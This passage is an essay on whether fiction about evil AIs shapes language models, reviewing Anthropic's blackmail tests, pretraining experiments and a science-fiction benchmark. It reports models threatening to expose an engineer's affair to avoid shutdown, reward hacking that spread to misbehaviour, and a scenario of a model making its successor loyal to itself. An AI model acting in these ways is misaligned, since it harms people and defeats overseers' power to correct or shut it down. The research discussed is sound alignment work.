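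*WarGames* also contains a computer that teaches itself. It plays tic-tac-toe and then nuclear war against itself until it learns that nobody can win, and it calls off the attack. Reagan asked about the break-in, and Vessey could answer within a week because the computers existed and his staff could examine them. No general in 1983 could have found out as quickly whether a machine might improve itself beyond human control.

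### Models that have read the stories

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, including the plots of most famous science fiction and much discussion of them. A story about a machine turning on people could therefore help to produce such a machine, a possibility that earlier writers didn't have to consider.

The idea became news because of a 2025 test in which Anthropic placed models from several companies in invented situations. In one, an AI learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. The highest rate for any model was 96 percent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

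A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They mainly blamed gaps in the company's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't cover situations where Claude had to act by itself with software tools. In those situations, they wrote, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what its original training text had led it to expect of an AI. It had "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction, they wrote.

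The press dropped most of the caution. Leistner's (2026) headline was *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was similar, although it also quoted Anthropic blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Internet text is much broader than fiction and includes news reports and safety researchers' warnings.

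Kutasov and colleagues had two main pieces of evidence for the role of the original text. In one test, the AI misbehaved much more often when they gave it a name other than Claude, as though Claude's training no longer applied. Models also behaved better after training on new stories about admirable AIs. Together with documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of them dealt with blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions.

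This shows that good stories help, but they could help even if bad stories hadn't caused the misbehavior. To test whether bad stories were the cause, the researchers would have had to train a model without science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed the engineer. Fiction also wasn't the only remedy that worked. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma brought misbehavior on these tests down to around zero.

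Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did vary the original training text. They trained four small models from scratch on about 550 billion word pieces each. They trained the first on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most material about AI removed, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000. For the third and fourth, they used ordinary text plus about one percent of new documents. The third model's new documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the fourth's showed AIs behaving well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one.

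| Training text | Situations like those in the new documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

One of the situations comes from *AI 2027*. The model has to design its successor, and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. The test is therefore partly based on a scenario that warned about the behavior being tested, and an unfiltered model may have been trained on many similar warnings.

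The results give writers of such warnings little reason to stop. Adding text about bad AIs raised the first figure by six points but did not raise the second. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read only ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But text about bad AIs added near the end of the original training could leave a lasting effect. Adding text about good AIs made far more difference than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted through the further training.

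A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they only chose between two written answers. The filter also removed friendly and neutral text about AI, so the drop from 45 to 31 percent can't be attributed to removing fiction. The new documents also mixed science fiction and film plots with imitation research papers, news articles and textbook chapters.

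According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), other researchers at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues, showed in 2025 that bad behavior can also come from reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. The resulting model behaved well in ordinary chats but badly when it acted on its own. The bad behavior disappeared after the model was trained on documents that distinguished this kind of cheating from being bad in general. So the text a model is trained on may affect how far a fault spreads, even when that text didn't cause the fault.

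The same paper reports a concern of Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, that bears on self-improvement. Today's models mostly see themselves as assistants, and their training data includes plenty about helpful assistants. A much more capable successor might start to see itself as a superhuman AI, and nearly everything written about superhuman AIs is alarming. If he is right, the stories could influence models more just as the models become harder to control. Nobody has yet been able to test this.

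Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) report a more encouraging result in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model recall 824 works, mostly fiction, and write 9,056 questions about moments when a machine had to make a decision. Three people judged the possible answers to 51 of the questions. The machines in the stories had done what people wanted only 21.2 percent of the time. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human judges on 79.4 percent of the answers, and on 95.8 percent when given an improved version of Asimov's Three Laws. When the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, its agreement with the judges fell to 45 percent with the same laws.

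The comparison is narrower than the figure of 824 works suggests, because its 51 questions come from only six of them. Those six include *The Terminator*, *2001* and *R.U.R.*, so a low score for the machines was unsurprising. The questions are also based on the model's memory of the works rather than on the works themselves. The researchers excluded some decisions that didn't match the original story, but mistakes remained in the questions. In one, Skynet attacks to save the planet, whereas in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat.

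Sermanet and colleagues also argue that the story of an AI that turns the world into paper clips is improbable. The most common reason for a bad decision in their collection, at 14.8 percent, was that a machine misunderstood its instructions. Since Gemini understood what people wanted, they think an AI clever enough to be dangerous is unlikely to make that mistake. But Gemini only had to judge the answers, and an AI that understands what people want may still not do it. The models in Anthropic's tests often wrote in their reasoning that their next action could be considered blackmail, and then took it anyway.

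Models now write much of the fiction meant to improve other models. A model wrote Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs, and models from several companies wrote the nearly 15 million documents that Tice and colleagues used. No person could read them all, so the researchers had to judge the stories mainly by how the models trained on them behaved.
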